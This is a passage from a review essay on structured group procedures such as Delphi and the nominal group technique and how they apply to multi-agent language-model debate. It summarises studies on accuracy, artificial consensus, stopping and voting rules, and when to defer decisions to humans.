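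4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers are stable, even if members still disagree. Nobody has to give in so that the meeting can end.
5. The facilitator takes the median or mean of the final answers, so the members never have to negotiate a joint one.

The original version of Delphi begins with an extra round in which members say which issues matter. This round is close to the first step towards meta-agreement, but Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, report that experiments on Delphi always leave it out. We therefore know little about whether Delphi can give people a shared view of what is at issue.

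The nominal group technique lets members talk, but only at fixed points:

| Step | Problem in open debate that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Members silently write down their ideas | Early speakers steer everyone else's thinking |
| Each member in turn reads out an idea, and the facilitator lists it without discussion | Confident members take up the time, and facts that only one person knows go unmentioned |
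| The group clarifies each idea in turn | Members argue or vote about things they understand differently |
| Members vote privately, sometimes by ranking the ideas | Members copy the majority or their superiors |
| The facilitator adds up the votes | The group keeps talking until dissenters give in |

*Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (Miranda, 2026) describes a longer version of the nominal group procedure with two votes. After a preliminary vote, each member explains their choice, and everyone reflects privately before voting again. Members can't see how others will vote, so those who keep borrowing other people's explanations eventually contradict themselves.

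Neither procedure guarantees a consistent result. The private rankings in a nominal group can form a Condorcet cycle, and Delphi medians for connected quantities can contradict one another, as in Dietrich and List's example of a country's output.

### Accuracy or only agreement

Dalkey reports experiments from 1968 in which 14 groups of students answered about 350 general-knowledge questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

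Later studies mostly agree. By Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were also more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, again with two ties. However, seven of those twelve studies gave only qualified support, because the advantage either was not statistically significant or appeared only under certain conditions.

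Repeated rounds increase agreement more reliably than accuracy. Estimates generally converge, but in one study accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. In another, panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others.

Some of the gain may come from thinking again rather than from feedback. Two studies included a control group who repeated their estimates without hearing from anyone, much like the agents whom Hao and colleagues asked again. People who received feedback did no better than this group, and may have done worse. But the feedback was mostly averages, and reasons seem to work better. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their estimates less often than people who received averages or no feedback. When they did change, they tended to move towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most.

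Harold Sackman argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". That seems too harsh given the later results on accuracy, but anonymity does not remove all pressure on participants. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that a confident tone can signal status even when it is no indication of expertise. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that group size affected how often people changed their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them.

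The nominal group technique has no clear advantage over Delphi. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons, of which two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. One of the two favourable studies came from the technique's inventors.

One of the studies in which Delphi and simple averaging performed equally well is especially relevant to language models. The panelists all had the same information, so Delphi had no basis for improving their estimates, as Rowe and Wright remark.

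### A Delphi panel of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model. Each panel had five agents running on one model with different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each agent gave an estimate with a written rationale. A mediator agent then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming the panelists or recommending a value. The panelists revised their estimates once, and a program combined them.

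The study's best results come from a single round, so they don't test the feedback. Panels saw how often various AI agents succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the success rate of one more agent. Across three benchmarks, estimates by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate. The panels did use the evidence, since the correlation within each type of task fell from at least 0.71 to at most 0.30 when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks.

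Three other tests used two rounds and replicated earlier studies of human experts. In one, panels estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, and Opus's by 13, while two human panels differed from each other by 17. In another, panels estimated how much melting ice would raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, and both models' medians were about half the human median. These quantities have no known true value, so agreement with human experts is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

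Changing the personas mattered less than changing the model. In a study of ransomware, the estimates differed as follows:

| Average difference in percentage points | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Feedback removed about four-fifths of the difference between personas but hardly affected the difference between models. However, the two models were on separate panels and neither received the other's estimates, so they might have converged on a mixed panel. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical forecasters moved the panel's average estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus.

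Assigning many roles to one model may therefore add little variety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a Delphi panel of 50 virtual experts with 40 roles, from economist to futurist. The paper credits the roles with capturing a broad range of perspectives, but all 50 experts ran on GPT-4o mini.

One question from the ransomware study shows how an anonymous majority can override a correct minority. The panels had to estimate the average ransom after a successful attack. Their briefing said that victims pay in 30% of cases and that the average payment is $550,000 among those who pay. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five agents instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

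The fifth Opus agent first estimated $575,000. After reading that the panel's mean was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher, it cut its estimate to $275,000 because the original was an outlier. The fifth GPT-5.1 agent kept its estimate, explaining that the others had probably included victims who paid nothing.

Names did not influence the Opus agent's change of mind. Sharing rationales did not help, because the agents that had multiplied the figures did not mention doing so. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten agents started within 6% of $550,000. A clarification step like the one in the nominal group technique might have revealed the misunderstanding, though agents that share a misreading may not see anything to clarify.

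### Agents with different values

Convergence is a different problem when the question has no correct answer and the panel is meant to show where values conflict. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) calls it "artificial consensus" when agents assigned conflicting values choose the same option.

Sela ran 120 deliberations on two policy questions. In each deliberation, three agents argued for one option apiece over three rounds. Seven other agents then read the whole debate and ranked the options separately, each guided by a value such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity. In 25 deliberations on each question, all the agents ran on Mistral 7B. In the other 35 on each question, the seven ranking agents each ran on a different model. All the models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and Sela describes them as having 7 to 9 billion parameters.

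Sela's index of concentration is 100% if all seven agents have the same first choice, and 14% if the most popular option has only three supporters, the fewest possible. On average it was:

| Question | One model | A different model for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to protect children at risk | 70.9% (5.6 of 7 agents) | 46.1% (4.5 of 7) |
| How to make housing affordable | 46.0% (4.5 of 7) | 22.9% (3.4 of 7) |

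Some of the agreement about children may be genuine, since one option gave families far more support than the others. It won all 25 deliberations with one model and 32 of the 35 with several. On housing, the choice of models changed the outcome. Public housing won 23 of the 25 deliberations with Mistral alone. With several models, rent control won 15 deliberations, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were tied.

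The seven agents never saw one another's rankings, so they could not have copied them. Sela suggests that they agreed because they had the same training, or because the debate's arguments drew them away from their assigned values. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the agents did not rank the options before reading the debate.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the agents represented their values better. Three of the seven agents were assigned security as their value. The one running on Google's Gemma 2 consistently chose established methods, but the one running on a Qwen coding model often argued from performance. Sela also examined pairs of values that ought to conflict. On both questions, the agents disagreed and each reasoned from its own value in only 34% of cases. Sela tested only one model alone, Mistral 7B, and another might have produced less agreement.

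Before settling on this design, Sela tried three forms of Delphi feedback, and all of them failed:

- Agents read summaries of all the other agents' criticisms and reconsidered. They fled to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported.
- Agents read criticism only from an agent with an opposing value. Even one relevant counter-argument could make them abandon their position, and a second round made this worse.
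- Agents reread their own reasoning and checked it against their assigned value. In ten test runs, none changed its vote.

Sela concludes that models of this size either fully keep or fully give up their position. The larger models in Lorenz and Fritz's study were more flexible. The GPT-5.1 agent considered the majority's estimate and rejected it for a good reason, and the Opus agent moved most of the way towards the majority.

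In a final test, Sela left the agents' answers unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each agent's reasoning reflected its assigned value. Agents with higher scores got more weight in the vote. This reduced concentration to 40.8% on child protection but raised it to 26.6% on housing, because the two highest-scoring values there both tended to favour deregulation. The weights changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. For human panels, Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights because it is hard to know who the best experts are. Their advice seems sensible here too, since explaining an assigned value well does not justify giving a model a larger vote.

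### What feedback does to individual claims

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared free discussion with several structured procedures. Five agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed 40 short news stories, and other models split the agents' messages into claims. The study scored from 0 to 1 how far the agents made the same claims and took the same view of them.

Each structured procedure was tested in two versions. The basic version kept only the order of steps and the rules about who saw what. The full version added instructions that protect variety. In Delphi, for example, the moderator had to report minority views, reasons on both sides and remaining uncertainty. Policy Delphi is a variant in which members set out their positions and finish by summarising their disagreements.

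| Procedure | Similarity at first stage | Similarity at last stage | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.22 | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| Delphi, basic | 0.38 | 0.62 | 10.9 |
| Delphi, full | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14.9 |
| Policy Delphi, basic | 0.36 | 0.60 | 10.6 |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.25 | 0.39 | 16.5 |
| Nominal group, basic | 0.35 | 0.66 | 10.4 |
| Nominal group, full | 0.24 | 0.45 | 13.2 |

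Jiang and colleagues conclude that repeatedly pooling information makes agents more alike. Agents in the basic procedures were already more alike than those in free discussion at the first stage, before they had read anything from one another, so the two need to be compared with care. During the discussion, similarity rose by 0.24 in basic Delphi and 0.28 in free discussion, so anonymous feedback did little to stop the agents from converging. With the full instructions, similarity in Delphi rose by only 0.03.

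This variety came with lower retention of the original story. The agents' messages scored 0.63 for retention in full Delphi and 0.71 in free discussion. Agents saw the story only at the first stage, so new points could easily displace its facts. Showing them the story at every stage might prevent this. The study didn't measure whether the agents' claims were correct, so its results don't show whether the extra claims were useful.

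### The nominal group technique among agents

The study by Jiang and colleagues seems to be the only controlled comparison of language-model agents that includes the nominal group technique. In its version, each agent finishes by writing a private summary instead of voting privately. Nobody appears to have tested whether the complete technique makes agents more accurate than open debate does.

Other systems only draw on the technique. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it as a basis for combining answers that a model gives in several expert roles. *MDTeamGPT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites it as background for a system of medical agents. The agents first answer separately, and a lead physician agent sorts their statements into points of agreement, points of conflict and views that only one agent holds. But the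 agents then continue the discussion until they are unanimous, for up to ten rounds, which the nominal group technique is designed to avoid. The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but it also stored lessons from earlier cases, so the score doesn't show how much the structured discussion contributed.

### Which steps matter for agents that share a model

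Anonymity probably matters less among copies of a model than among people, since Hu and Qu's small models often followed a wrong answer even when it was not attributed to anyone. An expert label strengthened the effect, so removing titles such as "senior doctor" is still worthwhile.

Hiding who gave an answer also doesn't prevent shared training from leading every copy to the same mistake. Dalkey points out that when the truth lies within the range of the estimates, the median is generally closer to it than most of the estimates are. If all the copies overestimate, the median is also too high, and further rounds will only bring the lower estimates up towards it.

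The steps most likely to help give an agent something it could not have produced alone. If agents hold different documents, each should report its facts in turn before any agent proposes an answer, since disclosure at the start greatly helped Li and colleagues' agents on hidden profiles. Copies with the same documents can still share arguments that some of them missed. The ransom example suggests leaving the average out of the summary and asking each agent how it understood the question, since the average gave the Opus agent a reason to move but no evidence that it was wrong. Jiang's results suggest including minority views in the summary. No experiment has tested separately whether each of these changes improves accuracy.

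A private final vote is easy to add, but it helps only if agents would otherwise hide their dissent. It can't restore a view that an agent has already abandoned, so the program should keep the first-round answers. On one measure, disagreement within Opus's ransomware panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19 after feedback, compared with 0.73 to 0.55 among the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and by disagreement between different base models. Of these steps, only using several models can reveal a mistake common to every copy of one model, provided the other models don't share it.

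## Consensus or recorded dissent as the goal

A Delphi study can end with its members still divided, whereas many multi-agent debates continue until the agents are unanimous. There are three points at which a procedure may demand agreement:

- The stopping rule may keep members talking until they agree.
- The decision rule may require every member to support the result.
- The report may have to present a single view.

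A procedure can require agreement at only one of these points. A cabinet may decide a policy by a divided vote and then present it as unanimous. An appeal court hears argument for a limited time, decides by majority and publishes the dissenting judges' reasons, so it doesn't require agreement at any point.

A panel of agents can work like the court. Suppose three of five agents find a contract enforceable, and two disagree because of a clause the others did not discuss. The program can return "enforceable" and add that two agents disagreed because of that clause. The answer is as definite as a unanimous one, and a lawyer reading the report knows which clause to check.

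### Arguments for consensus and for dissent

One argument for consensus is that it makes decisions legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, trace this idea to Rousseau, who held that people remain free under collective decisions that contain only what they all want. The philosopher Joshua Cohen requires only that free and equal people could agree to the outcome after reasoning together. Neither version gives much reason to seek unanimity among language models, since the people who must live with the decision are not the ones agreeing to it.

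Consensus can also produce a coherent plan. If agents vote separately on each part of a software design, the winning parts may not work together. Agreeing on the whole design avoids this, but so does voting between whole designs. Finally, an agent that must convince everyone has to answer every objection, which may expose mistakes. This benefit depends on the objectors holding out until they get an answer.

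One reason to preserve disagreement is that the minority may know something the majority has missed. A split vote is also a sign that the answer may be wrong. Disagreement may also reflect values that no evidence can reconcile, which is why Sela wanted to preserve it among agents with conflicting values. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss, argues that appeals to the common good can favour the interests of the powerful over everyone else's.

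### Agreeing on what may be disputed

Dryzek and Niemeyer think that it makes little sense to be for or against consensus in general. They distinguish three things people can agree about, and give each a weaker counterpart that they call meta-consensus:

| | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The same values should come first | The other side's values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | The policy will have certain effects | The other side's beliefs are credible |
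| Preferences | One option is best | These are the options, and this is how they are related |

Meta-agreement belongs in the bottom right cell. Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend seeking meta-consensus while letting people disagree about the matters in the middle column. Dryzek adds in a short note that meta-consensus makes a collective decision easier whatever method the group uses, so it is compatible with majority voting.

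Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. "Pragmatists" wanted to keep the road for the sake of the local community, and "preservationists" wanted to close it for the sake of the forest. "Optimists" also put the forest first, but wanted to keep the road because they thought it could help the environment, for example if tourists came to care about the area. A report of the votes alone would group the optimists with the pragmatists. If it also included their reasons, readers could see that evidence about tourism might change the optimists' minds but probably not the pragmatists'.

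A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options for the road. At first, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted to close it. The jurors had also come to see the choice as one between closing the road and keeping it open in any form. With effectively only two options, a cycle was impossible, even though five jurors still disagreed with the majority.

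People who disagree much more deeply can also reach meta-consensus. After a long dialogue on HIV prevention in Colorado, gay activists and fundamentalist Christians agreed in writing that prevention methods must suit communities with a range of moral views. The resulting measures included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of these. When a later conversation about whether being gay was a choice began to grow heated, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

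Meta-consensus is risky because it always excludes some views, and Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that politicians can manipulate which ones. They suggest this may have happened in Australia's debate about becoming a republic, where opponents of an appointed president made distrust of politicians the main issue.

### Problem solving and prediction

Landemore and Page (2015), in *Deliberation and disagreement*, argue that the value of consensus depends on the task. They consider it the ideal outcome of deliberation in pure problem solving. In prediction, they think a group should generally not use consensus as a stopping rule and may do better to end with what they call "positive dissensus". Landemore's *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* similarly treats deliberation as a tool for solving problems and majority rule as one for prediction.

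The distinction makes sense if members can recognise a good solution when they see one. Someone who finds the flaw in a proof can show it to the others, who then have no reason to keep disagreeing. Forecasters usually can't check one another's answers like this, but their errors can cancel out. Suppose three forecasters estimate a shop's sales at 40, 60 and 80 units, and the true figure is 55. Their estimates are wrong by 15 on average, but the mean estimate is 60, which is wrong by only 5. If discussion changes the estimates to 62, 66 and 70, the average error falls to 11, but the mean estimate is now wrong by 11 too. Siebe's "tragic rise in competence" can therefore occur with estimates as well as votes.

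### Voting and consensus rules in model debate

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for ending a debate between three agents running on Llama 3 8B. Under three consensus rules, the discussion ended once more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. Under four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted, with another round if there was a tie. The average scores were:

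| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning: SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning: StrategyQA (several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning: MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The voting averages leave out approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer.

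Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. But on two of the three knowledge tasks, the gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Voting's lead on reasoning comes mostly from MuSR, where the small model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The large gap disappeared with Llama 3 70B, which did follow the prompt. On SQuAD, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, but consensus did better when the answer was missing.

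The experiment also changed the stopping rule along with the decision rule. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but agents could not vote before the end of the third round. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as agents talked longer before voting, so we can't tell how the two would have compared after equally long discussions. Limiting the discussion helped more than most changes of rule. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 7.4 points when agents saw only one another's latest solutions instead of conversing.

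The better rule may also depend on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, asked agents whether articles of Japanese law supported a given statement:

| Accuracy (%) | Vote without debate | Debate, then voting | Debate until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

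Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models correct one another's errors, while smaller ones agree too easily. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only four models on 264 questions, and a vote without debate did best for both the strongest and the weakest model.

### When to stop

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, propose a stopping rule between a bare majority and unanimity. It uses stance entropy, H, the same measure of disagreement that Wan and colleagues used. The debate stops when H falls below

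θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

Here n is the number of agents, and H_max is the entropy when all possible answers are equally common, which is 2 bits for four options. Bilgin and colleagues chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on 100 four-option questions.

With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so the agents must keep debating until they are unanimous. With seven agents, the threshold is 1.25. A 3–2–2 split has an entropy of 1.56, so the debate continues, but a 4–3 split has an entropy of 0.99 and ends it.

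The rule is less sensible with ten options because H_max is higher. Three agents can stop when split two to one. Seven agents can stop at 2–2–2–1, with three answers tied for first, because entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, not whether one is ahead.

Seven agents answered ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro as follows:

| Debate stops at | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: tokens | Llama-3.1: accuracy | Llama-3.1: tokens |
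|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 43.2% | 4,801 | 46.4% | 2,602 |
| Unanimity | 43.0% | 6,727 | 46.6% | 4,119 |
| Low stance entropy | 45.0% | 3,150 | 47.0% | 1,860 |

The differences in accuracy are small for a test of 100 questions, even though the researchers ran it five times. The saving in tokens is much clearer. On the yes/no questions in StrategyQA, stopping at a majority gave the best results overall.

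A debate can also stop because it is getting nowhere. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents stop debating if they agree, keep restating different answers, or keep swapping answers. In the last two cases, the program passes the question to a further stage instead of pressing the agents to agree. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) instead applies a statistical test to a judge model's score of how much the agents agree to decide when to stop.

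### Why later agreement carries less information

Suppose three agents answer 100 yes/no questions. Before discussion, they all agree on 80 and get 72 of those right. They split two to one on the other 20, and the majority is right on 12. They then discuss every question. Afterwards, a human has time to check 20 answers, starting with those on which the agents still disagree.

| | Before discussion | After, if every dissenter yields | After, if only mistaken dissenters yield |
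|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers | 80 (72 right) | 100 (84 right) | 92 (84 right) |
| Split votes | 20 (12 right) | 0 | 8 (0 right) |
| Errors among the 20 that the human checks | 8 | about 3 | about 9 |

The majority's answers are the same in all three columns, and 84 of them are right. Before the discussion, a unanimous answer has a 90% chance of being right, and an answer with a split vote has a 60% chance. If every dissenter yields, all the answers become unanimous and each has the same 84% chance, so the human can only choose which ones to check at random. Discussion makes agreement more informative only if mistaken dissenters yield more readily than correct ones.

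In November 2026, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, found something close to the middle column. Three agents with different medical roles analysed a question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses, and each agent read the summary and voted again. The results for Qwen3-32B on questions from the United States medical licensing exam were:

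| | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong vote | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Value of agreement for detecting errors (AUROC) | 69.2 | 54.3 |

AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer has less agreement behind it than a right one, counting ties as half, so 50% is no better than chance. Across three models and two sets of questions, one of them in Vietnamese, AUROC fell from 62–69% to 54–57% after consultation. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed.

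On the American questions, when the agents were unanimous after consultation, they were right 81 to 94% of the time if they had also been unanimous before it, but only 58 to 63% of the time if they had started with a two-to-one split. Someone who saw only the final votes could not tell these cases apart.

Lone dissenters adopted the majority's answer almost as often when they were right (59 to 72% of cases) as when they were wrong (63 to 78%). In a simulation based on the recorded votes, AUROC stayed at 61 to 68 if only mistaken dissenters switched, even though the agents became unanimous about as often. The loss in AUROC therefore came from correct dissenters switching rather than from convergence itself. A panel of three different models had the same problem.

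Using the first votes takes little extra work, because the program already has them. If a human can review a fifth of Qwen's answers, choosing them by the first votes leaves an error rate of 10.2% among the rest, compared with 15.5% when choosing by the final votes. A program can also skip the consultation when the first votes are unanimous. This changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points and cut model calls from nine per question to between 4.5 and 7.

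Other experiments also suggest recording votes early. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round of debate. An extra ballot to verify the answer corrected errors only if it came before the debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents who had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents who spent the same number of rounds reflecting alone.

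A useful report would include the agents' reasons as well as their first votes. Wang and Yang describe agents that gave no reasoning steps after a debate, so the final messages may not explain even a unanimous answer.

### When to act and when to ask a human

In April 2026, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, proposed a method called conformal social choice, which turns a debate into a list of answers that remain plausible. It works as follows:

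1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. The program does the same for a set of calibration questions whose right answers are known. It finds a threshold that the right answer's average probability nearly always reaches. For a 95% target and 99 calibration questions, the right answer must reach it on 95 of them.
3. On a new question, the program keeps every option whose average probability reaches the threshold.
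4. If one option remains, the program acts on it. If several remain, it sends the list to a human. If none does, a human reviews the whole question.

Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the agents give option A an average of 94%, the program acts on A. If they give A 70%, B 20% and the other options less than 10% each, a human chooses between A and B.

The method guarantees that the list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and the designer chooses the round in advance. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so accuracy may be below 95% when only one option remains. It also doesn't apply to a program that stops the debate as soon as the list shrinks to one.

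Wang and colleagues tested the method on debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. In the final round, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. The method left more than one option on the list for 81.9% of these, so it would have sent them to a human. It would also have sent 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents all agreed on the right answer, or more than two unnecessary referrals for every unanimous error it caught.

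Results varied greatly between subjects:

| | Maths | Physics | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average options left before debate | 1.26 | 2.09 | 3.73 | 6.99 |
| Average options left after debate | 1.01 | 1.27 | 4.13 | 6.91 |
| Unanimous wrong answers flagged | 11.4% | 70.7% | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous right answers flagged | 0.6% | 8.4% | 69.3% | 95.9% |

In physics, debate shortened the list while the share of lists containing the right answer stayed close to 95%, so the agents' probabilities had become more informative. Debate did not have this benefit in health and law. In law, the threshold for keeping an option fell from 2% to 0.3% after debate because the agents sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability, so several options remained for nearly every question. When the program stopped as soon as one option remained, it acted on only 6.2% of law questions, and a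 human who received the rest still had a long list to consider.

In maths, the method missed 31 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the agents were right so often that the program could reach the 95% target without catching many of their mistakes.

A much simpler rule did about as well overall. Sending a question to a human whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95% caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and also flagged 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The conformal method adds the guarantee and the list of alternatives, but it needs a fixed set of options and calibration questions with known answers. A panel choosing between housing policies has no known answers for calibration, but it can still report how its members voted and which values or beliefs divided them.
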